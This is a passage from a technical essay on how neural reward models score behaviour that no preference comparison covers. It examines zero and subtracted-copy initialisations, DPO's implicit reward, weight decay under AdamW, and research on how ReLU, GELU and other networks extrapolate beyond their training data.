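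If all weights and biases are zero, every hidden unit outputs zero, so the first derivative vanishes. The second and third vanish because $a_j = 0$. Only the output bias $c$ still affects the reward. For a preferred segment of $k_+$ steps and a rejected one of $k_-$ steps, the derivative of the loss with respect to $c$ is $-\sigma(-m)(k_+ - k_-)$, which is zero when the segments have equal length or when a language model gives each response a single score.

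The whole gradient is therefore zero, and gradient descent leaves the network where it started. Momentum and weight decay don't change this, because the gradients and weights are all zero. The loss stays at $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and the predicted probability of every preference stays at 50%. Extra ReLU layers don't help, because their activations and gradients are also zero. If the segments differ in length, $c$ does change, but the network can learn only a constant reward per step, which amounts to a preference for longer or shorter segments.

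A network with all-zero weights satisfies the neutrality claim perfectly, since no unsupported prediction ever leaves zero. Unfortunately, no supported prediction leaves zero either.

Two experiments fit this derivation, though neither was designed to test it. Verma and Kambhampati compared five initializations on the 7×7 grid, with three runs each. Setting every weight to zero gave little variation between runs but poor returns, as expected for an agent whose reward stays flat.

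The other experiment comes from *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024). Their method, SDP (sub-optimal data pre-training), trains the reward model to output zero on poor behaviour before any human feedback arrives. Setting all weights and biases to zero would be a simpler way to get the same output, but when they tried it on Walker-walk, a task in which a simulated robot learns to walk, performance dropped significantly. The paper doesn't specify whether this test used comparisons or numerical ratings of single clips. With ratings, the output bias would get a gradient, because the model has to match a number rather than a difference. The network could then learn the average rating, but not which states deserve more reward.

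In both papers, a different initialization gave roughly the same initial function, up to a constant, and trained well. So how a network's predictions respond to changes in its weights matters just as much as what it predicts at the start.

### Zero scores with live hidden layers

A simple repair is to set only the output layer to zero and leave the hidden layers random. In the formula, every $a_j$ and $c$ is zero while $w_j$ and $b_j$ keep their random values. The initial reward is then exactly zero on every possible input, whether or not any data cover it. But the hidden units still respond to their inputs, so the derivative with respect to $a_j$ is no longer zero, and the output weights move at the first step. The hidden weights start to move at the second step, when the output weights are no longer zero. (The same device lets a designer add a learned correction to an existing reward without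 changing that reward at the start.)

Write $h(x)$ for the list of hidden-unit outputs at $x$. With all rewards at zero, $\sigma(-m)$ is one half, so a step on one comparison gives an arbitrary input $z$ the reward

$$r(z) = \frac{\eta}{2}\,h(z)\cdot\big[h(x_+) - h(x_-)\big].$$

This is a linear model with random features and shares the problems of linear models. Suppose the preferred and rejected inputs are orthogonal and have equal length, and the hidden layer is very wide with zero biases. The inner products then follow from the correlation formula for random ReLU networks. The table gives the rewards after one step, as multiples of the preferred input's reward.

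| Input | Angle to preferred | Angle to rejected | Reward after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0° | 90° | 1.00 |
| Rejected | 90° | 0° | −1.00 |
| Unseen, same direction as preferred, five times as long | 0° | 90° | 5.00 |
| Unseen, opposite to preferred | 180° | 90° | −0.47 |
| Unseen, at right angles to both | 90° | 90° | 0.00 |

The last input's reward stays at zero because that input is equally similar to the two options. In a narrower network, even this is only approximately true, because the random features don't average out completely. With 128 hidden units, the last input's reward typically moves about 15% as much as the preferred input's, and whether it rises or falls depends on the seed.

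Another repair keeps standard random weights everywhere and subtracts a frozen copy of the untrained network. If $f_\theta$ is the network and $\theta_0$ its starting weights, the reward is

$$r(x) = f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x).$$

Again the initial reward is exactly zero on every input. The frozen copy doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the gradients are the same as those of the ordinary network, and all layers can learn from the first step. This method requires storing and running a second network. Ordinary weight decay also causes a problem, because it shrinks the live network but not the frozen one. If decay alone halves both layers of a two-layer network without biases, the live network's output falls to a quarter, and the reward becomes $-0.75 f_{\theta_0}(x)$, which is the random initial function scaled down and with its sign flipped. Decay preserves the zero reward only if it pulls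 the weights towards $\theta_0$ instead of towards zero.

### Training the network towards a constant

The remaining methods train the initial function to be flat, so they need example inputs and can only guarantee flatness near those examples. Verma and Kambhampati let the agent explore for 15 episodes without any reward, and before the first comparison they trained the reward model to predict the same nonzero constant for every state the agent had visited. When they set the constant to 0.4, the model predicted a reward of about 0.4 for nearly all cells of the 7×7 grid.

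The choice of 0.4 over zero doesn't affect comparisons between paths of equal length. Returns on the 7×7 grid were better than with the other four starts, and they varied less between runs than with any start except all-zero weights. The method also beat Kaiming initialisation on the 15×15 grid. The initial rewards were less uniform there, but still more uniform than under Kaiming initialisation in the far cells that exploration had not reached. The results are encouraging, but they come from a simulated human and two small grids. A network that predicts a constant reward across a few dozen unvisited cells may not do so for a robot posture or a paragraph unlike anything in its data.

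Muslimani and Taylor tested a related way of starting the reward model on harder tasks. They collected 50,000 state-action pairs from an agent acting at random, labelled each pair with zero, the lowest reward the environment can give, and trained the reward model on those labels. They also put these data in the agent's memory and trained the agent briefly, so that the first clips shown to the teacher would differ from the random behaviour.

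They added SDP to four existing algorithms on nine simulated robot tasks, four involving movement and five involving manipulation. A program used the true reward to generate the preferences. SDP significantly improved either final performance or learning speed in 23 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task, and it never made either significantly worse. PEBBLE's average return on Walker-walk with 100 comparisons rose from 174 to 490, and its success rate on a hammering task with 7,500 comparisons rose from 10% to 66%. The competing algorithms also received the random data, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the gains. SDP also beat PEBBLE in a study with 16 human participants, on two simpler tasks with 40 and 48 comparisons.

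The contribution of the initial rewards to the improvement is harder to determine. On Walker-walk with numerical ratings, the full method did better than either pre-training the reward model alone or giving the agent extra practice alone.

Another test examined more directly which inputs the network should be trained to score at zero. The researchers replaced the 50,000 real state-action pairs used in pre-training with random numbers of the same dimensions, but kept the real data in the agent's memory. Final performance fell significantly, so pre-training on noise was evidently a poor substitute for pre-training on behaviour the agent could produce.

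Zero in SDP also stands for the worst possible reward, not a neutral score. The method works because random behaviour on these tasks earns close to nothing, which Muslimani and Taylor checked against the true rewards. When they gave the zero label to data from a fully trained agent, the method failed. SDP therefore gives a useful score to one kind of behaviour that nobody has compared, but labelling that behaviour zero means judging it to be bad. For behaviour unlike the random data, the initial score still depends on how the network extrapolates.

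### Reward heads on language models

A reward model for text consists of a pretrained language model, called the backbone, and a new output layer, called the head. Stiennon and colleagues initialized the head at random. If the backbone's final hidden representation $h$ has 4,096 entries of about size 1 and the head's weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, a common default for new layers, the initial scores have a standard deviation of about 1.3. Two responses to the same prompt often have similar representations, which makes their scores closer together.

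Setting the head to zero makes every initial score zero. The reward model can still learn because the backbone already produces informative representations, whereas it couldn't if every weight were zero. The first comparison changes other scores by the same formula as with a random hidden layer, except that the similarity between inputs now reflects what the language model learned from its training text. What the reward model learns can therefore extend to responses with different wording. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained reward models to prefer agreement. Reward models with a head then ranked paraphrases of these responses correctly every time.

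This is a success for a designer who wants good generalisation, but it also means that the paraphrases' scores moved away from zero even though no comparison covered them. With a pretrained backbone, unsupported scores move in more sensible ways, but not necessarily by less.

A theorem in the same paper helps to show how long a head's random initial weights matter. It assumes a frozen backbone, single-token training responses and comparisons that some head can rank perfectly. Gradient descent without weight decay then turns the head towards the direction that separates preferred from rejected responses by the widest margin, whatever the initial weights. Two heads with different initial weights will therefore eventually agree on any pair of responses that this direction ranks clearly.

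However, as in any linear model, training can't change the part of the initial head that is orthogonal to every difference $h(x_+) - h(x_-)$. That part only becomes small relative to the learned part, which keeps growing. If the features of two unseen responses differ only in such a direction, a head initialized at random will give them different scores however long it trains, while one initialized at zero will score them equally.

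### The implicit reward of direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model and trains the language model itself on the comparisons. Its reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the implicit reward that Razin and colleagues studied,

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model and $\beta$ is a positive constant. With $\pi = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ at the start, the ratio is 1 and the reward is exactly zero for every text the model could write. In effect, DPO subtracts a frozen copy, as in the earlier construction, but it does so to log-probabilities.

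Probabilities must sum to one, so the implicit rewards of the responses to a prompt are tied together:

$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta} = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x) = 1.$$

If training lowers some implicit rewards, others have to rise, even for responses that appear in no comparison. Razin and colleagues analyse the simplest case, a prompt with single-token responses and a frozen backbone. Each token has its own row of output weights, and training never changes the row of a token that doesn't appear in the comparisons. Two unseen tokens therefore keep equal implicit rewards throughout training. Their shared reward still changes when the probabilities of the compared tokens change, because all the probabilities must sum to one.

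Suppose the reference model gives the preferred token a probability of 1% and the rejected one 50%, and training raises the preferred token's logit (its score before normalisation) by 1 and lowers the rejected token's by 1. The probabilities then sum to about 0.70 before normalisation, so the unseen tokens become 1.43 times as likely and their implicit reward rises from zero to $+0.36\beta$. If both compared tokens had started at 10%, the same logit changes would have lowered that reward to $-0.10\beta$. In both cases the unseen tokens' reward is no longer zero, but it is still halfway between the rewards of the preferred and rejected tokens, as an uncompared option's is in a reward table.

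With longer responses this order fails too, because responses share tokens. Razin and colleagues derive how the first training step changes the reward of any unseen response. The change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the unseen response and one from a compared response. Each pair contributes the similarity of the hidden representations at the two positions, multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2. The coefficient is positive if the tokens match and can be negative if they don't. Training can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase, which has similar representations but different tokens.

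In the experiment on agreement, this happened almost every time. Implicit reward models ranked the original responses perfectly but got only about 2% of the paraphrased pairs right. If the implicit rewards of the paraphrases had stayed at zero, every pair would have tied and counted as half right, giving a score of 50%. The 2% accuracy means training moved the rewards of the unseen responses, nearly always in the wrong direction.

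*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) seems to contradict this by arguing that DPO has no explicit gradient signal to make a good response more likely if the comparisons leave that response out. This is correct about the loss, which contains no term for such a response. But the paper also says that DPO has no mechanism to raise the probability of an uncovered response, which is too strong. Shared weights and normalisation can both raise it, although neither effect depends on whether the response is good.

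*Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses during training. This probability fell steadily under DPO but stayed stable under a modified loss called BDPO. The paper concludes that DPO moves probability to responses outside the data, including irrelevant ones. Probability must move in that direction because the total is fixed, but the amount is uncertain. Any particular long response has a tiny probability, so losing all of it would hardly affect the rest. The effect is large only if many similar responses also lose probability. *Rethinking DPO* argues that this is likely because of how language models generate text, but the combined probability of two responses doesn't measure it.

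Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, explain in more detail how the scores of compared and uncompared text can drift together. They found that preference training adds much the same vector, which they call the common-mode offset, to the model's final hidden states at every position, on different prompts, and for both chosen and rejected responses. In four runs that ended badly, the offset lowered the scores of both responses by 15 to 65 nats per token (a drop of one nat in log-probability divides the probability by about 2.7), but changed the margin between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats. A loss that depends only on margins does little to prevent such a shift.

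In the worst cases, the offset raised one irrelevant token above all others, and the model repeated it endlessly. This happened mainly with a loss that averages log-probability over the tokens of each response. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with this loss on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, 99% of the samples were repetitive or nearly empty. They then added a reference model to the same loss, so that every response started with a score of exactly zero. After training, 99% of the samples were still repetitive or nearly empty, even though no comparison covered text like this.

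Standard DPO did not collapse on the same data, even with three times as much training. At most 3% of its samples were degenerate, and an independent reward model preferred its samples to the base model's about two times in three. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how long each loss keeps pushing the responses apart. The averaged loss continues until the margin is about 42 nats per token. DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole response, so a margin of about 0.3 nats per token is enough. DPO also developed an offset, but a much smaller one. Most of these settings had only one run, and nearly all started from models without instruction tuning, so the exact thresholds may not hold elsewhere. But the test with the added reference model is hard to reconcile with the idea that a zero start alone protects unsupported scores.

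### What survives the first step

The tangent-kernel formula implies that an unseen input keeps its initial score after a comparison only if it has the same kernel value with both options. Each start gives the network a different kernel. With a zero output layer, the kernel measures the similarity of the last hidden layer's outputs. With a subtracted copy, the earlier layers contribute as well. After training towards a constant, the kernel depends on the resulting weights, and for DPO it depends partly on the tokens. Among the starts considered here, only setting every weight to zero guarantees that every input has equal kernel values with both options. This includes the compared options themselves, so the comparison doesn't change their scores either.

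A better initialisation can't remove the problem, because the kernel differences that cause it are also how a reward model generalises. If training on a comparison changed only the scores of the two options in it, the network would be a reward table, and its scores for new behaviour would be uninformative. A designer can only hope for a kernel that changes the scores of similar inputs and leaves those of dissimilar inputs alone.

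In a network whose kernel barely changes during training, an unseen input's final score is its initial score plus whatever the comparisons added. Starting at zero removes the first source of error, but the second can grow with the data. If each of 10,000 comparisons moved an unseen score by the same small amount in a random direction, the movements would mostly cancel, and the total would typically be about 100 times that amount. If annotators consistently favoured a quality the unseen input has a lot of, such as length, the movements would all have the same sign and could add up to 10,000 times that amount. A zero start does not oppose this drift, so the proposal relies on weight decay to do so.

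## What weight decay does to a neural reward model

In a reward table, weight decay can oppose any drift in an unseen option's score, because nothing else acts on that option's entry. A neural network has no separate entries, so decay shrinks weights that the network uses to score both compared and unseen inputs.

### Why shared weights limit decay

If decay shrinks weights that the model needs to rank the compared options, the margins fall, the loss rises, and the next gradient steps push the weights back up. Because the comparisons maintain these weights, any unseen input whose score depends on them keeps its score too.

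In a network with one hidden unit and no biases, weight decay gives an option nobody has compared a score of zero only when it is strong enough to erase the learned preference too. The network's reward for a number $x$ is $r(x) = v\,\mathrm{relu}(ux)$. A person prefers the option at 1 to the option at 0, and nobody has compared the option at 5. If $u$ and $v$ start small, positive and equal, they stay equal. With a squared penalty of strength $\lambda$ below 0.5, training settles where $\sigma(-r(1)) = \lambda$, so $r(1) = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the option at 1 scores 2.2 and the option at 5 scores 11.0. With $\lambda = 0.3$, they score 0.85 and 4.2. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or above, both weights go to zero, and so does every score.

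Larger networks behave similarly. In a ReLU network with $L$ layers of weights and no biases, multiplying every weight by a positive number $a$ multiplies every reward by $a^L$. If all the weights in a three-layer network shrink by 10%, a margin of 3 falls to about 2.2 and a score of 6 on an unseen input falls to about 4.4, which is still twice the margin.

For the same kind of network, one can also work out the score of any input $z$ once training with a squared penalty has settled. The pull of the penalty then exactly balances the data gradient on every weight, which gives

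$$r(z) = \frac{1}{\lambda L}\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \sigma(-m)\,\big[K(z,x_+) - K(z,x_-)\big],$$

where $K$ is the tangent kernel of the trained network. The initial scores no longer appear in the formula, although $K$ may still depend on the starting weights. This is a real benefit of decay, since it means that enough training removes the random scores a network starts with. But the terms that remain are the kernel differences that moved the unseen scores in the first place.

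If a hidden unit is inactive for every compared input, the comparisons give its weights no gradient, so decay shrinks them unopposed, as it would in a table. The predicted reward for an unseen input that activates only such units would drift back towards neutral, but most inputs probably also activate units that the compared inputs activate. Decay also has an indirect effect. Among the many functions that fit the comparisons, it favours those with small weights, and one theory of how networks extrapolate starts from such functions.

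Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the activations to a standard size. Shrinking the weights just before such a layer hardly changes its output, so the $a^L$ rule doesn't apply directly. Christiano and colleagues' reward model for robots had no normalisation layers, so it follows the rule except for the effect of its biases. Their Atari model normalised the output of all four convolutional layers, so shrinking the weights lowers its scores mainly through the two layers that follow.

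### A penalty in the loss and decay outside it

For plain gradient descent, adding a squared penalty on the weights to the loss has the same effect as weight decay, which shrinks the weights directly at each step. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that the two differ for Adam, a widely used optimiser. Adam divides the recent average gradient of each weight by the typical size of that weight's gradients. A penalty in the loss adds $\lambda\theta$ to the gradient before this division, so weights with large gradients shrink less than they would under weight decay.

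Their alternative, AdamW, applies decay outside the division. In the form that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda\theta,$$

where $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ are running averages of the gradient and its square, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The guide gives $\lambda = 0.1$ as typical for training language models.

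The choice between putting the penalty in the loss and using AdamW matters a lot for weights that the comparisons don't affect. With the penalty in the loss, their gradient comes entirely from the penalty, and Adam's division cancels $\lambda$. Each weight then moves towards zero by about the learning rate at each step, at least at first, however weak the penalty is. With a learning rate of 0.003, a weight of 0.1 loses most of its size within about 50 steps. Under AdamW with $\lambda = 0.01$, it loses about 0.15% in the same time. So putting the penalty in the loss does more to remove scores that depend only on unused weights, but it shrinks shared weights with large gradients less.

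Loshchilov and Hutter found that AdamW reduced test error on image classification by about 15% in relative terms. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so this is evidence about generalisation near the training data, not about scores far from it.

### How much the weights shrink

Each AdamW step multiplies a weight by $1 - \eta_t\lambda$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, and then adds the data's contribution. Over a whole run, decay alone multiplies the starting weights by

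$$\prod_t (1 - \eta_t\lambda) \approx \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_t \eta_t\Big).$$

Weight decay with $\lambda = 0.1$ shrinks a language model's weights by about 0.1% over 1,000 steps of fine-tuning at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Small networks for control tasks use much higher learning rates. For example, *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) used a rate of 0.003 to train three-layer networks, with 256 units per layer, to score robot behaviour. At that rate, $\lambda = 0.01$ would shrink the weights by about 26% over 10,000 steps.

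Weight decay also shrinks the weights only slightly under published recipes for language reward models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained all the weights of models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons, or 500 steps at 600 comparisons per step. At their constant learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a decay of 0.1 would shrink the weights by about 0.05% over those steps. Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, used a decay of 0.1 and only 8 comparisons per step, so one pass through their roughly 40,500 comparisons took about 5,060 steps.

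| Training run | Learning rate | Decay λ | Steps | Shrinkage from decay alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (illustration) | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Small control network (illustration) | 0.003 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 26% |
| Aouad and colleagues | 0.00001 | 0.1 (assumed) | 500 | 0.05% |
| Miao and colleagues, 4-billion-parameter model | 0.00004 | 0.1 | 5,060 per pass | 2% per pass |

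*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) list AdamW and a learning rate but no weight decay value, so the decay may have been zero or the software's default. *Nemotron-Cascade* used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$ and 256 comparisons per step. With those settings, even a decay of 0.1 would shrink the weights by only 0.1% over 1.28 million comparisons.

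A decay value is also hard to interpret without knowing how the software applies it. In Loshchilov and Hutter's original algorithm, the learning-rate schedule scales the decay but the base learning rate does not, whereas the common convention multiplies the decay by both. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) reports a decay of $10^{-5}$ and a learning rate that falls linearly from at most about $9.4\times10^{-5}$. Over 1,000 steps, this decay would shrink the weights by about 0.5% under the original convention and by about 0.00005% under the common one.

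Suppose each step pushes an unseen score up by the same amount in a linear model. With these figures, decay removes only about 0.05% of the total drift in the language-model illustration and 14% in the control illustration, because it has less time to act on the later pushes. Decay stops the drift from growing only after several times $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, where $1/(\eta\lambda)$ is a million for the language model and about 33,000 for the control network. At typical fine-tuning settings, then, decay barely changes the unsupported scores that result from the starting weights and the comparisons.

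### What decay pulls towards

Stronger weight decay would help only if it pulled the model towards a neutral function. In a network trained from scratch, it pulls every weight towards zero, and a network whose weights are all zero gives every option a score of zero. But decay also shrinks the scores of options that have been compared, and if every weight reaches zero, training can't move the weights away from it, just as it can't in a network that starts there.

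Under full fine-tuning, decay also shrinks the pretrained backbone's weights, which would damage the language model long before they reached zero. A damaged backbone doesn't give neutral scores, because the head still turns its representations into numbers. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, point out that weight decay assumes weights centred on zero and can therefore make a pretrained model forget what it has learned. At a shrinkage of 0.1%, both the damage and any pull towards neutral are probably too small to notice.

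Weight decay applied only to the head would not act on the backbone, which may be the source of most of the growth in the scores. Shrinking the head by 10% would still lower every score by 10% for a given backbone. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The head's weight vector had a length of about 1 both before and after training. In the two 3-billion-parameter models they tracked, the difference between the hidden representations of preferred and rejected responses grew steadily.

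Decay has a better target when the designer trains low-rank adapters (LoRA). LoRA freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices, $BA$. One of the two normally starts at zero, so the backbone is unchanged at first. Decay on $A$ and $B$ then pulls the backbone back towards its pretrained weights. If the head also starts at zero and decays towards zero, the target is the neutral function the model started from. If the head starts at random and has no decay, the target depends on the weights the head has learned.

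Miao and colleagues used LoRA. Shrinking both thin matrices by 2% per pass reduces their product by about 4%, which is still a weak pull towards the pretrained weights. The reward model also has new layers on top of the backbone, and any decay on those would pull them towards zero.

Another option is to replace the usual penalty with $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}|\theta - \theta_0|^2$, which penalises distance from the starting weights. If the head starts at zero, this pulls the model towards a neutral function without damaging the backbone. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović used such a penalty because a single 551-million-parameter model both wrote and scored responses, and they wanted to preserve its writing. Their coefficient was 0.5, and training ran for 23,040 steps while the learning rate fell from $3\times10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-7}$. If the learning rate scales the penalty, as in the common form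 of AdamW, the penalty would shrink a change made at the start of training by only about 1.9% by the end. Because the penalty also acts on shared weights, it pulls back the scores of compared responses as well as unseen ones.

### Tuning decay by validation loss

Christiano and colleagues trained each reward model in their ensemble on comparisons sampled with replacement and held out a fraction $1/e$, or about 37%, of the data for validation. During training, they adjusted the strength of their squared penalty to keep the loss on the held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training comparisons. If the ratio is high, the model is probably memorising individual judgements, which a stronger penalty should reduce, and if it is low, the penalty could probably be weaker.

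This is a sensible way to control overfitting, and it probably improves scores for behaviour similar to the judged clips. But both losses depend only on compared clips, so two reward models that agree on those clips would have the same ratio even if their scores for all other behaviour differed by 100. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind of behaviour would normally narrow the gap between the losses and so call for a weaker penalty, even though it would add no data about the rest of the agent's behaviour.

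Christiano and colleagues normalised the rewards after fitting, which also cancels part of the effect of weight decay. If decay halves every raw reward, normalisation undoes the halving. Decay can therefore affect the agent only by changing the relative sizes of the rewards.

One of their experiments suggests that the penalty was not enough to make a reward model safe on new behaviour. They collected comparisons only at the start of training and apparently left the penalty in place. On Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The researchers attribute this to the agent visiting different kinds of states as training went on, so that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. In another experiment, they removed the squared penalty and kept only dropout, which switches off random units during training. They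 evaluated both changes by the agent's true reward, so neither experiment shows whether the penalty moved unsupported scores closer to zero.

Other papers vary related settings. *RewardBench 2* (2025) varies the number of epochs, the learning rate and the starting model. *BaseReward* (2025) tests a penalty that pulls the scores of chosen and rejected responses towards zero, with strengths from 0 to 0.1, and leaves it out of the default recipe. This penalty acts on scores rather than weights, and only on responses in the training data. *reWordBench* (2025) comes closer, because it varies the strength of a penalty on score differences between paraphrases and tests the model on transformed inputs. A stronger penalty made the rankings more robust, even for a transformation very different from paraphrasing.

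None of these experiments varied weight decay and measured how far scores on unfamiliar inputs were from neutral. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical reward models with different amounts of decay, then compare their scores on responses unlike any in the comparison data. The test would need to include both raw scores and scores relative to the margins between compared responses, because shrinking every score uniformly would bring them all closer to zero without reducing a policy's incentive to produce the unseen responses.

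## How neural networks extrapolate beyond their training data

Most research on how neural networks extrapolate concerns tasks other than reward modelling, such as classifying images or fitting simple curves, and two of its main findings seem to conflict. In some experiments, the output keeps changing linearly as the input moves away from the training data, which in a reward model would give some unfamiliar behaviour enormous rewards. In others, the output drifts towards a constant. This resembles the neutral prediction a designer wants, although comparisons don't determine the constant's value. A reward model could do either, depending on its inputs and architecture.

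### Straight lines away from the data

A ReLU network consists of linear pieces. Each hidden unit switches on or off at some boundary, and as long as no unit switches, the output is a linear function of the input. The number of pieces is finite, so a straight path away from the origin eventually enters a piece that it never leaves, and from there the output changes at a constant rate.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that a network's output becomes nearly linear soon after a straight path leaves the training data. Their first theorem covers an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, trained on squared error with very small gradient steps. From a point at distance $t$ from the origin in direction $v$, moving a further distance $h$ in the same direction changes the output by an amount that approaches $\beta_v h$ as $t$ grows. The slope $\beta_v$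 depends on the direction and the training data. The difference between the actual slope and $\beta_v$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$.

A unit's bias matters less as the input grows. A unit is on when $w\cdot x + b$ is positive, and at distance $t$ in direction $v$ this sum is $t\,(w\cdot v) + b$. For large $t$ the first term dominates, so the unit stops switching on or off. If the weights and bias come from the same normal distribution, 25% of the units still switch beyond distance 1, about 3% beyond distance 10, and about 0.3% beyond distance 100.

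This theorem is relevant to the proposal to start at zero and apply weight decay. The formula for the trained network has no term for an initial function, so it describes a network that starts at zero on every input. Of the functions that fit the training data exactly, the trained network has the smallest squared norm in the tangent kernel's feature space, so it is the one a very weak squared penalty would select. The proof requires only that the weights on those features be finite, so a stronger penalty would change the slopes but leave the lines straight. The same argument should apply to training on comparisons, although Xu and colleagues trained only on squared error.

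Xu and colleagues tested more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and training settings, with inputs of one, two or eight dimensions and networks of two or four layers. For each trained network, they picked 5,000 random directions and recorded 100 predictions along each, starting at the edge of the training data and extending beyond it by about ten times the data's range. They then fitted a straight line to the predictions in each direction. In more than 96% of cases, the line explained over 99% of the variation.

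Linear extrapolation is sometimes correct. The networks extrapolated linear functions well when the training data covered every direction from the origin, but much worse when one input was constant throughout training or some inputs were always positive. If people do prefer a robot to run faster, a reward model that extends the trend may be right about speeds nobody has judged, and a neutral score would be wrong. But sparse comparisons are unlikely to cover every direction, and the slopes in the uncovered directions depend on how the network happened to fit the data.

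Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this linear growth pushes a classifier's confidence in one of the classes toward 100% as almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. The only condition is that no two classes have identical slopes in the same linear piece. The gap between two class scores then grows in proportion to the input, and softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, converts a large gap into near certainty.

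The Bradley–Terry model likewise turns larger differences in reward into more confident predictions. If the reward rises by 0.1 per unit of distance along some path, an option 30 units further out has a reward 3 higher, and the model predicts that a person would prefer it 95% of the time. At 100 units, the prediction is above 99.99%, even if nobody has judged anything in that direction.

The result of Hein and colleagues holds for any weights that meet the condition, regardless of initialisation or weight decay. Weight decay can make the slopes smaller, but the network then reaches the same confidence at a greater distance. They used weight decay in all their image experiments because it is known to reduce overconfidence, but still proposed extra training on noise images to lower confidence far from the data. A zero slope is possible in principle. In *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation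 and Learning*, Hong and Kratsios (2024) show how to construct, for any finite set of points, a one-input ReLU network that passes through the points and is constant beyond them, but ordinary training is not guaranteed to find such a network.

Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks behave in the opposite way. Each unit responds only near one training point, like the fading kernel in the earlier example, so every class gets about the same probability far from all the data. The reward predicted by a model of this form would return to zero there. If the absolute values of the model's weights sum to 100 and each unit's response at distance $d$ is $e^{-d^2}$, an input at distance 3 from every training point gets a reward of at most about 0.012 in absolute value. Hein and colleagues called it a very important open problem to get a similar guarantee for a class of neural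 networks.

### Smooth activations

Many language models use a smooth activation such as GELU instead of ReLU. A GELU network can grow on both sides of its training data, even though a single GELU unit is close to zero for large negative inputs and close to linear for large positive ones. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks with one hidden layer to fit $x^2$ between −3 and 3. A network with 64 GELU units returned about 1,100 at 200 and 1,180 at −200, but the true value at both points is 40,000.

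The network's output diverged on both sides because 34 of its units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. The positive-weight units produced a slope of about 5.5 on the right, and the negative-weight units produced a slope of about −5.9 on the left. Across several widths with three random seeds each, 14 of 15 GELU networks diverged on both sides. In the remaining network, every input weight ended up positive, so the output on the left returned to the output bias.

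With sigmoid units, which flatten on both sides, the network's output stopped growing but levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the training values never exceeded 9. A reward model with bounded units could likewise give unfamiliar behaviour a reward more than twice as high as any it gave in training.

### Drift towards a constant

All of these networks had few inputs, whereas Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied networks that take images or text. They found that predictions on unfamiliar inputs tended to become more alike and to approach the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored its input. This is the average label under squared error and the share of each class in the training data under cross-entropy. A classifier trained with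 cross-entropy on 70% cats and 30% dogs would therefore drift towards predicting 70% cat and 30% dog on unfamiliar inputs.

Kang and colleagues used eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. The image networks were convolutional, and the text network was DistilBERT, a small transformer. The researchers trained classifiers with cross-entropy, reward predictors with squared error, and regression models that predict a mean and a standard deviation with a Gaussian loss. The unfamiliar inputs included corrupted photographs, sketches of objects the network had seen only in photographs, and skin images from patients in other countries.

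*Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* measures how unfamiliar a test set is by training a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The out-of-distribution score is the average probability the classifier assigns to test inputs being from the test set. A score of 0.5 means the classifier can't tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it always can. As the score rose, the networks' predictions moved closer to the optimal constant, which is the fixed output that minimises training loss when the input is ignored. This pattern was fairly consistent across datasets, losses and architectures. With the Gaussian loss, the predicted standard deviation rose on unfamiliar inputs, so the outputs were not just shrinking towards zero.

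Kang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the score. If a test set contains only one narrow type of training example, the classifier can easily distinguish it from the training data, even though the network may handle it well. The evidence is also weaker for text than for images. To make the shift larger, the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident on examples they get wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the average prediction towards the class shares.

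Weight decay doesn't seem necessary for the drift, because Kang and colleagues used none for three of the eight datasets. This is good news for a designer whose fine-tuning settings make decay negligible, but it also means these results give no reason to add decay.

### Shrinking features and leftover biases

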